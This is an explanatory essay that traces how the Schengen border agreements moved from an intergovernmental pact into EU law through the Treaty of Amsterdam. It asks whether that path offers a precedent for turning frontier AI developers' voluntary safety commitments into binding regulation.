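# From the Schengen Agreement to EU law: a precedent for turning frontier AI developers' safety pacts into binding rules?

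## What is being compared with what?

The Schengen Area is a group of 29 European countries, home to more than 450 million people, that have largely stopped checking travellers at the borders they share. It is named after a village in Luxembourg. Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands met near there on 14 June 1985 and signed a short agreement to phase out checks at their common borders. All five belonged to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of today's European Union (EU), but the Schengen Agreement was an ordinary treaty between governments, made outside the Community and without its other five members. A longer treaty, the Schengen Convention, followed in 1990 with the detailed rules. In 1999 the Treaty of Amsterdam, which amended the EU's founding treaties, made the whole body of Schengen rules (the "Schengen acquis") part of the EU law that every new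 member had to accept.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make pacts about safety. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed the first deadlines under it in early December. The same week, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, several of them joined Microsoft in signing ten broad principles drafted by the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation after a meeting with King Charles III. Neither text is legislation.

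Many people would like legislation to follow. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A US bill of July 2026 would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Some developers are also asking for legislation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision. According to the Toda Peace Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks transparency rules are no longer enough and binding regulation is necessary.

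The two pacts began in similar circumstances. The European Community's members could not agree on abolishing border checks, so the willing ones went ahead without the rest. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the White House accord as a stopgap too, made while Congress is at an impasse and President Trump opposes federal legislation. But the Schengen signatories were governments, which write and ratify the EU's treaties, so they were among the lawmakers when their pact became EU law. OpenAI and Google can lobby Congress but cannot vote on legislation.

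Nobody seems to have compared Schengen with AI developers' commitments in any detail. Writers on AI governance usually compare AI with aviation or nuclear power. A comparison with Schengen has to draw on research on European integration and on AI governance, two fields that rarely overlap, and its conclusions are untested inferences from both.

### The institutions that make EU law

Six states founded the Community with the Treaty of Rome in 1957, and by 1985 it had ten members. It became part of the European Union in 1993, and the Union replaced it in 2009. The Community could make laws that its member states had to obey, whereas most international organisations can only make recommendations to their members or broker treaties between them.

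Four institutions matter here. The European Commission, whose members are supposed to act independently of their home governments, proposes legislation. It also monitors compliance and can take a member state to court. The Council consists of one minister from each member state, and in 1985 it alone had the final say on nearly all Community laws. The European Parliament, directly elected since 1979, could do little more than give opinions in 1985. Later treaties gave it more power, and most EU laws now need the approval of both Parliament and Council. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, rules on what the law means and whether a member state has broken it. In two judgments of the 1960s, *Van Gend en Loos* and *Costa v ENEL*, the Court held that people could rely on Community law in national courts and that it prevailed over conflicting national law. Those judgments are a large part of why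 it matters whether a rule is part of EU law or belongs to a treaty outside it.

On many subjects the founding treaties required the Council to act unanimously, so a proposal with nine governments in favour and one against failed, however small the country that objected. (An abstention did not block it.) A single government could therefore veto a proposal without persuading any of the others. On other subjects a qualified majority was enough, with larger states having more weight, and one government could not block a proposal alone. Border checks faced a further obstacle, because the member states disagreed about whether the Community had the power to abolish them at all. The treaties of the day also had no procedure for a smaller group to go ahead within the Community's own framework, so states that did not want to wait had to sign a separate agreement outside it.

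Bringing Schengen into EU law also required unanimity. Every member state must sign and ratify a change to the founding treaties, so the United Kingdom and Ireland, which had stayed out of Schengen, had to agree to its incorporation. They agreed, with opt-outs for themselves.

### Voluntary, binding, enforceable

Sources use the word "binding" inconsistently when describing AI pledges. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. LaCasse, relying on the news outlet Semafor, calls the accord's December deadlines "binding" and adds that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Stan, writing about the same deadlines, says the pledges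 remain voluntary.

A commitment is *binding* if breaking it is a legal wrong, and *enforceable* if a court or public authority can act on the breach. Treaties often bind states without being enforceable in practice, because no court has jurisdiction. A "morally binding" promise is neither binding in this sense nor enforceable, though breaking it may still damage a company's reputation.

"Voluntary" is harder, because people use it for three different freedoms:

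- **Free to join.** Nobody has to sign.
- **Free to leave.** A signatory can withdraw whenever it likes.
- **Free to break.** A signatory can keep its name on the document, ignore what it says and face no legal consequence.

These come apart in practice, and Schengen is a good illustration.

| | Free to join? | Free to leave? | Free to break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Convention, once a state had ratified it | Yes | No | No, though no common court could enforce it |
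| Schengen rules as EU law, from 1999 | Not for new EU members | Only by leaving the EU or changing its treaties | No, and the Court of Justice has a role |
| A developer's safety promise | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A statute with the same content | No | No, short of leaving the market | No |

In the 1980s and 1990s, states could choose whether to join Schengen, but ratification bound them. Under the general law of treaties, a state must do what it has promised and normally cannot withdraw unless the treaty or the other parties allow it. After the Schengen rules were incorporated into EU law in 1999, countries entering the EU could no longer choose whether to join Schengen, because its rules came with membership.

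A developer's promise normally leaves all three freedoms intact. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from their commitments at any time and for any reason, with minimal immediate repercussions. One of his examples is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and later dropped the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. The table includes the word "usually" because of negligence law. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so a promise that becomes common practice can count against a company that ignored it, but only if somebody has suffered harm and sued.

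Developers' freedom to leave a pact or break it matters so much because they compete with each other. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all developers may be better off if everyone is careful, but one that cuts corners moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Getting everyone to sign does not solve this. According to *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum essay on global AI governance, a solution would require developers to gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them.

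Removing all three freedoms at once may not be the best remedy. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a game-theoretical model to compare ways of punishing unsafe conduct. Sanctioning all unsafe behaviour unconditionally could be socially harmful. When developers were free to commit but liable to sanctions once they had done so, the outcomes were beneficial in every scenario in the model. The game is stylised, and real developers' payoffs may differ. Still, the arrangement that did well roughly resembles the Schengen Convention, which combines free entry with a duty afterwards, whereas the White House accord has only the free entry.

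### What counts as codification

Codification, as the word is used in debates about AI, means turning a commitment into a legal duty that a public authority can enforce. (EU lawyers also use it for something duller, the merging of a law and its later amendments into one clean text. The 2016 version of the Schengen Borders Code is a codification in that sense.)

A developer's promise to hire an outside auditor for its models is codified when a legislature, or a regulator with powers from one, requires developers of a certain kind to have an audit and allows an authority to penalise those that do not. Three other developments can look similar. If the developer's rivals start hiring auditors too, they are copying a practice, and any of them can stop. If a standards body publishes a specification of what a competent audit covers, the industry has a technical standard, which companies may follow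 or not unless a law or contract requires it. If governments sign a treaty in which each undertakes to require audits, the governments have a duty, but in most legal systems the developers have none until a national legislature acts.

A practice can become law, sometimes slowly. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US federal law required seat belts, according to AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*. Wildeford sees a regular sequence in such cases, from individual companies' internal policies to joint commitments with governments and industry best practice, and then to binding regulation if best practice proves insufficient or too few companies follow it.

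Codifying a promise also doesn't determine how demanding the resulting duty is. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with international approaches up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The route from promise to statute worked in those cases, but a statute that copies a loose promise will be just as loose. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A law based on the accord would keep that weakness unless its drafters filled in what the companies had left open.

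Schengen was an unusual case under this definition. The rules that entered EU law in 1999 were already binding because the states had ratified them as treaties. The Treaty of Amsterdam moved them from one legal system into another with stronger institutions, which is better described as incorporation. A developers' pact, by contrast, would have to be given legal force for the first time, by someone other than its signatories.

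### What a precedent can show

Schengen is a precedent only in the everyday sense of an earlier case that people use to reason about a new one. It is not a legal precedent, which is a ruling that later judges must either follow or give reasons for not following. People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from everyday precedents, and each kind requires different evidence.

One well-documented case is enough to support the most modest conclusion, that something is possible. Schengen shows that a pact made by some members of a legal order outside its law can later become part of that law, even with opt-outs. But the signatories were states. To extend the conclusion to companies, one has to show either that the difference between states and companies does not matter or that something else can replace the signatories' own lawmaking power.

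The Schengen case would be more useful if it showed what made the move from agreement to EU law work. The outcome alone can't show this, so one has to trace the steps and look at similar attempts in which a supposed cause was missing. An example from the literature on nuclear precedents for AI is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which bases its analogy with nuclear energy on features that the two industries share, above all concentration. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so governance can focus on five to ten very large firms. Readers can check those numbers, and they can also dispute whether concentration made nuclear controls work.

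Analogies like this go wrong when they leave out the conditions that made the precedent work. The Toda Peace Institute criticizes Amodei for this, saying that he invokes nuclear weapons to convey the danger of AI but largely drops the institutional lesson of the nuclear age when he turns to international policy. Wildeford, who uses aviation as an example, concedes that it has a similar problem, since airlines had decades to turn voluntary practice into rules. Schengen took fourteen years to go from signature to EU law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. If the Schengen path depends on having time, such rapid progress is a serious objection to using it for frontier AI.

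The most ambitious conclusion is about how likely outside pacts are to become law, and one case cannot support it. Estimating that likelihood requires a list of pacts that includes those that stayed outside or died, compiled without first looking at how each turned out. People remember Schengen because it succeeded. Seat belts and aviation likewise come up in discussions of AI because law followed practice. Industry codes that faded away without leading to a statute are harder to name, but nobody can work out a success rate without them.

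## Why did five states act outside the Community, and what did they build?

The dispute over border checks was partly about who should benefit from free movement. In the early 1980s a Belgian could take a job in France without a work permit, but still had to show a passport or identity card at the border. Some governments thought the Community should let its own nationals cross internal borders unchecked and keep the checks for everyone else, while others wanted to end the checks for everyone.

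The difference decides whether the border post can close. If only Community nationals may pass freely, the post has to stay, because an officer must check people's papers to find out who they are. If everyone may pass, the post can go, but each country then relies on its neighbours to turn away people it would have refused itself. The United Kingdom was the main opponent of letting everyone pass. It controlled immigration at its ports and airports and had no identity cards for police to inspect inland, so it had more to lose than countries with long land borders. Because the Council needed unanimity, the British objection was enough to block the change.

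Governments that wanted open borders saw the difficulty too. Stanley-Becker (2019), in *Citizens’ Europe*, reconstructs the negotiations from diplomatic files that governments had kept closed for thirty years. In those files, a French foreign ministry paper of December 1984 warned that officials could hardly tell Community nationals from other people once the border was open, and concluded that ending checks completely for Community nationals implied ending them for everybody. In 1988 Emile Cazimajou, who coordinated French policy on free movement, said of the two groups that "neither has their nationality written on their face."

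### From the lorry blockades to the Moselle

In February 1984, lorry drivers blocked border crossings from the English Channel to the Austrian Alps for a week to protest against customs checks that sometimes kept them waiting for twenty hours. The blockade was most effective at the Mont Blanc Tunnel between France and Italy, where it also held up people on their way to winter holidays. Millions of eggs spoiled in the cold, and factories ran out of parts. The public still sympathised with the drivers, and the blockade ended when governments promised to simplify the checks.

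France and West Germany had begun planning to ease checks at their shared border before the blockade, and the blockade gave them a reason to hurry. In May, President François Mitterrand and Chancellor Helmut Kohl set a deadline of July. At a summit in Fontainebleau on 25 and 26 June, the leaders of all ten member states called for police and customs formalities for people crossing borders inside the Community to end by the middle of 1985. This was a statement of intent that still had to be followed by Community legislation.

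Mitterrand and Kohl did not wait for the Community to act. On 13 July 1984 Roland Dumas and Waldemar Schreckenberger, Kohl's chief of staff, signed an agreement in Saarbrücken to gradually abolish checks at the Franco-German border, as CVCE's *The Schengen Agreement (14 June 1985)* records. Cars could pass the border post at reduced speed while officers watched, provided that the occupants were Community nationals and displayed a green disc on the windscreen. *In the Beginning was Freedom of Movement*, from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), describes the free movement of citizens before 1984 as "lip service". That understates the rights workers already had, but it is a reasonable description of the lack of progress on border checks.

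The Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg), which had moved their checks on people to their common external border in 1960, then proposed joining the Franco-German initiative. Danescu (2025), in *The Schengen agreements and the establishment of a borderless European area*, credits the idea to Luxembourg's prime minister, Jacques Santer. On 12 December 1984 the three governments sent France and West Germany a memorandum proposing that all five countries ease checks together.

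Talks opened in Brussels on 27 February 1985, with a central group to write the text and working groups on police and security, the movement of persons, transport, and customs. The Benelux memorandum gave more weight to goods and looked forward to a single policy on immigration from outside. France and West Germany cared more about travellers and crime, and would accept only similar national laws, with each state enforcing its own. They also refused any central responsibility for the external borders, and they got their way on both points.

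The hardest legal question was what status the agreement would have. Dutch law required parliament to approve agreements between governments, so the Dutch delegation suggested either that all five parliaments ratify the text or that it be only a statement of political principles. The other four governments feared that requiring ratification would let a single parliament block the agreement. Schreckenberger wanted the text to be binding under international law because many German federal and state agencies would have to carry it out. The French proposed applying the agreement provisionally from the start and ratifying it later. The Dutch accepted this because, in their view, the text would be only "politically binding on the governments". President Trump described the White House accord in similar terms.

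Junior ministers and Kohl's chief of staff signed the agreement on 14 June 1985 aboard the *Princesse Marie-Astrid*, a boat moored on the Moselle where Luxembourg meets France and Germany. Much of the European press ignored the event.

### What the 1985 Agreement contained

Most of the Agreement's 33 articles fall into two parts, one for measures that could start soon and one for aims that would take years. The first measure was due to start on 15 June, the day after the signing, according to the official text reproduced in EUR-Lex's *The Schengen acquis* (2000). Police and customs officers would as a rule simply watch private cars cross at reduced speed. They could still make spot checks, if possible off the main road so that other cars could get by.

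The green disc came from the Saarbrücken Agreement. Drivers who displayed it declared that they had followed border police rules and currency regulations and were carrying only goods allowed duty-free. The five states thus replaced routine inspection with self-certification and occasional checks. Any Community national could use the disc, so a Danish driver going from Brussels to Paris benefited even though Denmark had not signed.

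Under other short-term measures, officers were to stop routinely checking lorries' weight, technical condition and drivers' hours from 1 July 1985. People who lived near a border would be able to cross it away from the official crossing points and outside opening hours. The governments also promised to cooperate more closely on policing and to try to align their visa policies, if possible by the start of 1986.

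The long-term part stated the main aim in much weaker language. Under Article 17 the five promised only to "endeavour to abolish checks" at their shared borders and move them to their external borders, so a government that tried and failed would not have breached the agreement. They were to endeavour first to harmonise the rules on which the checks were based, and to take measures to protect internal security and prevent illegal immigration. Article 30 set a target of 1 January 1990, "if possible".

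In a few articles, the five undertook to press together within the Community for higher duty-free allowances for travellers and to support its efforts to harmonise indirect taxes. The Agreement set up no joint institution for them, only regular meetings of the authorities concerned.

Article 32 contained the compromise with the Dutch. Each government could sign with or without a requirement of ratification, and the Agreement applied provisionally from the day after signing, so governments did not have to wait for parliamentary ratification before applying it. It formally entered into force on 2 March 1986, according to the University of Oslo's *Agreement between the Governments of the States of the Benelux Economic Union* (1985).

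### Why the five stayed outside after 1985

On the day of the signing, the Commission issued a White Paper on completing the Community's internal market, which also called for the abolition of checks at internal borders. The member states then adopted the Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987 and set the end of 1992 as the deadline for "an area without internal frontiers". It allowed majority voting on much of the internal market but kept unanimity for the free movement of persons, so any government could still veto measures in that area. In an attached declaration, the governments reserved the right to cooperate among themselves on the entry and residence of people from outside the Community.

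The argument over who counted as a "person" also continued. Pierre de Boissieu, a French adviser at the Commission, argued in 1989 that the Act must cover everyone on Community territory because it did not mention nationality. The British government did not accept that reading.

Besides the veto, the five states had another reason to act outside the Community. They wanted open borders, but they also wanted to keep control of immigration and policing. In 1985 the Commission required member states to consult it before changing their policies on workers from non-Community countries. Three of the five, West Germany, France and the Netherlands, joined Britain and Denmark in challenging this at the Court of Justice. In 1987 the Court held that the Commission could require consultation on matters affecting the labour market, but had gone too far by including migrants' cultural integration. As Stanley-Becker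 reads the judgment, the states kept control over the movement of people who were not workers. A treaty among themselves let the five open their borders while keeping control of immigration and policing, and they might have preferred it even without the British veto.

People in the Community disagreed about whether the five states were helping or hurting it. Italy's prime minister, Bettino Craxi, objected to a "two-speed Europe". Catherine Lalumière, who signed the Agreement for France, argued that a Community-wide law would need so many exceptions to satisfy every member that it would leave little freedom of movement.

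The Commission observed the negotiations on the Convention but had no vote, and the five governments wrote the text. It had a stake in their success, because they were trying to abolish border checks on a small scale, and it was supposed to do the same for the whole Community by 1993. One of its officials wrote in an internal memo of January 1990 that if the five failed, people would conclude that the Community could not abolish checks either. The Commission called Schengen a "laboratory", a word the negotiators also liked.

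### The 1990 Convention

The General Secretariat of the Council's *The Schengen acquis integrated into the European Union* (2001) prints all 142 articles of the Schengen Convention of 19 June 1990. Article 2 replaces the cautious language of 1985 with a rule that people may cross internal borders at any point without checks. It does not mention nationality, so the five had settled the old argument about who could cross without checks by including everyone.

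They did add conditions for foreigners, meaning anyone who was not a national of a Community country. Those who had entered legally could travel around the area for up to three months without stopping at its internal borders. But they had to report to the authorities of each country they entered, on arrival or within three working days, unless that country exempted them.

Most of the Convention concerns what would replace the checks.

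| What internal border checks had been for | What the Convention put in their place |
|---|---|
| Deciding which foreigners may enter | Common entry conditions and equally strict checks at all external borders |
| Enforcing each country's visa rules | A uniform visa for stays of up to three months, valid in every member country |
| Controlling where asylum seekers could apply | Criteria that make one state responsible for each application |
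| Spotting wanted people and stolen goods | The Schengen Information System (SIS), a shared database |
| Stopping suspects from escaping abroad | Police cooperation, including a limited right to pursue suspects across a border |

The entry rules show how closely these parts depended on each other. An officer at an external border now decided on behalf of every member country. Article 5 required that a foreigner not be a threat to *any* of them and not be on their shared list of people to refuse. If somebody banned by Germany landed in Lisbon, the Portuguese officer had to know about the ban and normally had to enforce it. Portugal could make an exception, for example on humanitarian grounds, but the permission to enter was then valid only in Portugal, which had to inform the others.

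The officer would learn about the ban from the SIS. Each state ran a national section of the database, which its police and border officers could search, and a central computer connected the national sections. Because a wrong entry could do damage, the Convention allowed anyone harmed by the use of the database in one country to claim compensation from that country under its own law. If another state had supplied the wrong data, it normally had to reimburse the first. No state could receive personal data until it had data protection rules in force and an independent authority to supervise them.

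States also had to penalise airlines and shipping companies that brought in foreigners without the necessary travel documents, and carriers had to take back any passenger refused entry.

An Executive Committee decided everything the Convention left open. It consisted of one minister from each state and met in each country in turn. It could decide, among other things, how officers should carry out border checks, which documents could carry a visa and when a consulate had to consult another country before issuing one. All its decisions required unanimity, and any member could postpone a final decision for up to two months. National procedures could add a further delay, because under the Schengen Executive Committee's *Decision of the Executive Committee* (1993), decisions took effect only after every state had reported completing its own procedures for implementing them.

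The five states had acted outside the Community, where decisions required unanimity, but they adopted the same rule themselves. It worked better for them because fewer governments had a veto and all of them had chosen to take part. The arrangement had no court to settle disputes between its members, and the Committee did much of its work in secret.

### Why open borders came with more policing

The official reason for these compensatory measures was that each country would be only as well protected as the weakest external border. Ratifying the Convention would not by itself lift any border checks, because the five attached a declaration that it would not be brought into force until the preconditions were in place in all the signatory states "and checks at external borders are effective".

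Stanley-Becker illustrates the negotiators' fears with the case of a stateless Palestinian who reached France from Morocco as a stowaway. He worked there for several years, then went through Belgium to the Netherlands, which refused him asylum. He travelled to Germany and back, tried the United Kingdom, which returned him to the Netherlands, and finally left for Australia by ship. His case helps explain why governments wanted a shared database and a rule about which state handles an asylum claim. But he made all these journeys before 1995, while checks at the internal borders were still officially in place, so his case is at least as good an argument that those checks did not work.

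There are other reasons to doubt that open borders strictly required all these measures. The Benelux countries moved their checks to their outer borders in 1960 without a common computer system. The five had let cars drive past their border posts since June 1985, years before any of the main compensatory measures existed. But an area of five countries with large airports and ports is harder to protect than Benelux, and a quick look at passing cars was still a limited check.

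Politics explains much of the rest. In early 1985 German officials worried about rising asylum applications, many from Sri Lankan Tamils, and about people who then travelled on to Paris by train. In France the anti-immigrant Front National won seats in the National Assembly in 1986. Interior and justice ministries became as influential in the talks as foreign ministries, and they were unlikely to give up one means of control without gaining others. Stanley-Becker goes further and argues that Schengen fuelled the growth of a national security state, because free movement for Europeans rested on the surveillance and exclusion of foreigners.

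The compensatory measures made agreement possible among governments that would not have accepted open borders without them, but the start date then depended on whichever part of the package took longest.

### The clauses that prepared for absorption

Three of the Convention's final articles deal with its relationship to the Community. They are often taken as evidence that the drafters expected Schengen to become Community law one day.

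Under Article 134, the Convention applies "only insofar as [its provisions] are compatible with Community law". Member states could not escape their Community obligations by signing a treaty with each other anyway, so this was a smaller concession than it looks. The article was useful because Schengen rules would give way automatically if the Community legislated on the same subject. It also meant that those rules had to stay compatible with the legal system that later took them over.

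Article 140 opened the Convention to any member state of the Community, but to no other country. A newcomer had to negotiate an accession agreement that every existing party then had to ratify, so any of them could have blocked it, but none did. Italy signed in November 1990, Spain and Portugal in June 1991, and Greece in November 1992. Scholars still debate why they joined. By then nine of the Community's twelve members had signed, all but Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom. If the five had kept membership to themselves, moving their rules into EU law later would have meant imposing them on many governments that had never accepted them.

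Article 142 came closest to a plan for replacing Schengen. If the Community's members concluded conventions among themselves to create an area without internal frontiers, the Schengen states would agree on how to replace or amend their own rules, and they had to adapt any that conflicted with the new conventions. But they also had to take into account that Schengen might go further than those conventions, which gave them an argument for keeping its more ambitious rules.

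The asylum chapter was replaced in this way. Days before the Schengen Convention was signed, most of the Community's members had signed a separate convention in Dublin on which state should handle an asylum application. In 1994 the Schengen states agreed in a protocol that their asylum rules would lapse when the Dublin Convention took effect, which it did in 1997.

The rest of Schengen took a different route. Article 142 provided for new conventions among all the member states to replace the Schengen rules piece by piece. Instead, a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam brought nearly all the rules into EU law at once in 1999. None of the three articles required this. They made it easier by keeping Schengen compatible with Community law and open to the other members, but the governments still had to agree to it.

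### The way back to border checks

Article 2(2) allowed a state to reintroduce checks at its internal borders when public policy or national security required them. ("Public policy" is the usual English translation of *ordre public*, which covers serious threats to public order.) The state had to consult the others first and could keep the checks only for "a limited period". In an emergency, it could act at once and tell the others as soon as possible.

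The safeguard let each state judge for itself whether a threat was serious enough. The state had to consult the others, but they could not block its decision, and the article set no maximum length for a "limited period". In December 1995, nine months after the checks ended, the Executive Committee adopted a separate procedure for using the safeguard.

The clause let a state suspend the promise of open borders for a while, which made it easier for a nervous government to sign. This mattered all the more because the Convention's final provisions contain no procedure for withdrawal.

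### Ten years from signature to open borders

The five states had negotiated the 1985 Agreement in less than four months. They expected to sign the Convention in 1988, ratify it in 1989 and have it in force on 1 January 1990. In June 1988 they announced that a draft would be ready by the end of the year. In April 1989 Cazimajou told a meeting at the Commission that the work was "almost over". He explained that the compensatory measures on security were taking the time.

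Then, in November 1989, the Berlin Wall fell. West Germany had never regarded East Germany as a foreign country, but the Convention would have made the line between them an external border, with full checks on everyone, just as Germans were celebrating its opening. If the line was not an external border, the Schengen area's outer border would be East Germany's frontiers with Poland and Czechoslovakia, guarded by a government outside the Convention. This delayed the signing, planned for December 1989, by six months.

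In the minutes attached to the Convention, all five states noted that it would also cover East German territory after unification, and West Germany declared that East Germany was not a foreign country in relation to it. The five also set up a working party to follow the consequences of unification. This solved the legal problem but did not address how well officers would control the new eastern frontier.

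Ratification took another three years. France ratified first, in June 1991, though sixty deputies asked its constitutional court to find the Convention unconstitutional. The court refused. Gaullists opposed the Convention in defence of national sovereignty, and critics on the left, in France and later in Germany, opposed it in defence of asylum seekers. Germany amended the asylum article of its constitution in 1993, partly so that it could rely on other states' responsibility for asylum claims. The Convention legally entered into force on 1 September 1993, but the border checks stayed because the five states had promised in 1990 not to lift them until the preconditions were met.

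The main obstacle now was the SIS, the database that had to connect the police and border authorities of several countries. Technical problems with it forced ministers to postpone the opening of the borders again in early 1994. Danescu instead attributes the delay until 1995 to the upheavals in Eastern Europe and their effects on security inside the Schengen countries. The two accounts are compatible, because political change in the East made governments more anxious about opening their borders without the database, which took longer to build than they had planned.

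On 22 December 1994, ministers finally agreed to apply the Convention "irreversibly" from 26 March 1995 and to declare the SIS operational the same day, in a decision included in the Schengen Executive Committee's *The Schengen acquis* (2000). States had three months to train staff, load the remaining data and connect their national systems to the central one. The date also suited the airlines, which changed their flight schedules that day. Airports had to treat passengers from other Schengen countries like domestic travellers, and some needed new arrangements to separate them from others. The Netherlands had warned in 1990 that one airport might have difficulty meeting the deadline for these arrangements.

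On 26 March 1995 Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain began to apply the Convention in full. Italy and Greece had also signed it, but the Committee had decided that they did not yet meet the preconditions for applying it.

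## How did the Treaty of Amsterdam turn the Schengen rules into EU law?

Austria signed the Schengen treaties in April 1995, and Denmark, Finland and Sweden followed on 19 December 1996. By then all fifteen EU member states except the United Kingdom and Ireland had accepted the Schengen rules, but these were still not EU law.

Governments were already renegotiating the EU's founding treaties, in talks that had opened in 1995 and were due to end at a summit in Amsterdam in June 1997. One subject was how the EU should make decisions about borders. Since 1993 the EU had consisted of several parts, called pillars, each with its own way of making decisions. In the Community pillar, the Commission, Parliament and Court of Justice all had real powers. In the intergovernmental pillar that covered policing, criminal justice and immigration, governments decided unanimously and the other institutions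 had little say. Most governments wanted to move immigration and borders into the Community pillar, but Britain did not.

### How an exception for Britain made incorporation possible

The other governments had hoped that Britain would become more flexible if Labour won the election due in 1997. *EU*, a feature that the civil liberties group Statewatch published before the summit, describes how they gave up that hope. In December 1996 Tony Blair, then leader of the opposition, told other socialist leaders in Dublin that his government would keep its veto over border and immigration policy. In February 1997 Michiel Patijn, the minister for European affairs in the Dutch government, which was chairing the talks, said publicly that there was "no prospect of any future British government abandoning national frontier controls."

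This made incorporation possible, although it looked like a defeat for open borders. Britain could block a single rule for all fifteen members, but once the others accepted that it would be a permanent exception, they could write the exception into the treaty and bring Schengen into EU law for everyone else. The draft treaty of December 1996 had only a four-line comment that incorporating Schengen needed "further consideration". By mid-February the negotiators had a series of working papers about it.

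Ireland needed an exception because it shares a common travel area with Britain. About 70 per cent of people leaving Ireland were going to or through British territory, according to The Irish Times' *An Area Of Freedom, Security, And Justice*. If Ireland had joined Schengen without Britain, it would have had to put checks on the road to Newry, just across the border in Northern Ireland. In a declaration added to the treaty, the Irish government said it wanted to take part in as much of Schengen as the common travel area allowed.

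It was also easier for the thirteen to bring Schengen into EU law before the central and eastern European countries then applying to join the EU became members. If Schengen stayed outside EU law, each new member could decline to join it, and those that did want to join would need a separate accession treaty that every signatory had to ratify. Each new member could also veto any later attempt to incorporate Schengen.

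### The Schengen Protocol

The leaders agreed on the Treaty of Amsterdam in June 1997, and ministers from the fifteen countries signed it on 2 October. The treaty covers Schengen in a protocol, an annex with the same legal force as the treaty. The protocol's original text has only eight articles.

Article 1 authorised the thirteen signatories, listed by name, to "establish closer cooperation among themselves" within the EU's institutions. The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced closer cooperation, which let some member states use those institutions to make rules binding only on themselves. The five founders had no such option in 1985. A group of states would normally need the Council's permission to cooperate this way, but the treaty itself gave the Schengen states permission, so nobody could refuse it later.

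Under Article 2, the whole Schengen acquis, including the Executive Committee's decisions, applied to the thirteen as soon as the treaty took effect. The Council replaced the Committee on the same day. Nine of the thirteen had already put the Convention fully into effect, but Greece, Denmark, Finland and Sweden could not open their borders until the Council decided unanimously that they were ready.

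The remaining articles gave different countries different terms.

The United Kingdom and Ireland were not bound by the existing Schengen rules. Two other protocols let them keep their border checks and stay out of new EU laws on immigration and asylum. Under Article 4 of the Schengen protocol, they could ask at any time to take part in some or all of the Schengen rules, but each of the thirteen Schengen states had to agree. Britain could no longer veto Schengen. Under Article 5, if Britain or Ireland did not give notice within a reasonable period that it wanted to take part in a new measure, the others could go ahead without asking again.

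Britain soon used its right to ask for police cooperation without open borders, and the Council agreed in May 2000. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on European Union's *Ninth Report* of 2007, Britain joined all the provisions on policing and criminal law except the right of police to pursue suspects across a border. It was also to use the Schengen Information System (SIS), the shared database, but without the list of foreigners to be refused entry. By the time of the report it had still not connected, which officials attributed to technical difficulties and "acts of God", including a fire that destroyed equipment. Ireland obtained similar terms in 2002 but had not put any of them into effect by 2007.

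The European Union's revised protocol of 2007 made it riskier for Britain and Ireland to choose which Schengen measures to join. If either refused a new measure that built on a part of Schengen it had already joined, it could lose some of its existing participation. The Council was to preserve as much of that participation as it could without seriously harming how the system worked. Britain also lost several court cases over which new measures it could join.

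**Denmark** had signed the Schengen treaties, but it had obtained exemptions from parts of EU law after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. Under the protocol, where a Schengen rule was placed in the Community part of the treaties, Denmark's existing obligations continued under international law. When the EU adopts a new measure of this kind, Denmark has six months to decide whether to implement it. A rule about checks at the land border between Germany and Denmark can therefore bind Germany under EU law and Denmark under international law.

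**Norway and Iceland** were not in the EU. The Nordic passport union had let Nordic citizens cross the borders between their countries without passports since the 1950s, and Denmark, Finland and Sweden would not join Schengen if that meant giving it up. Norway and Iceland signed a cooperation agreement with the Schengen states in December 1996, which the EU replaced with a new agreement on 18 May 1999. The preamble, in the copy archived by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), mentions the aim of preserving the passport union. Norway and Iceland discuss new measures with the member states but cannot vote on them. If they reject a measure, the agreement ends unless both sides find another solution. Switzerland and Liechtenstein later joined on similar terms.

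**Future EU members** had the least choice. Under Article 8, every candidate had to accept the Schengen acquis in full, without opt-outs like Britain's. Accepting it did not entitle them to open borders. When the Council adopted the measures to implement the protocol, the member states put on record that the thirteen Schengen states would decide unanimously whether each newcomer was ready, so any one of them could delay the lifting of border checks. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007, but checks at their land borders did not end until January 2025.

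### What exactly had they incorporated?

An annex to the protocol defines the acquis in four items. The first three, the Agreement, the Convention and the accession treaties, are easy to identify. The fourth covers all the decisions and declarations of the Executive Committee, and measures adopted by bodies to which it had given powers. This item caused difficulty because the governments had signed the treaty incorporating these documents before agreeing on which documents they were.

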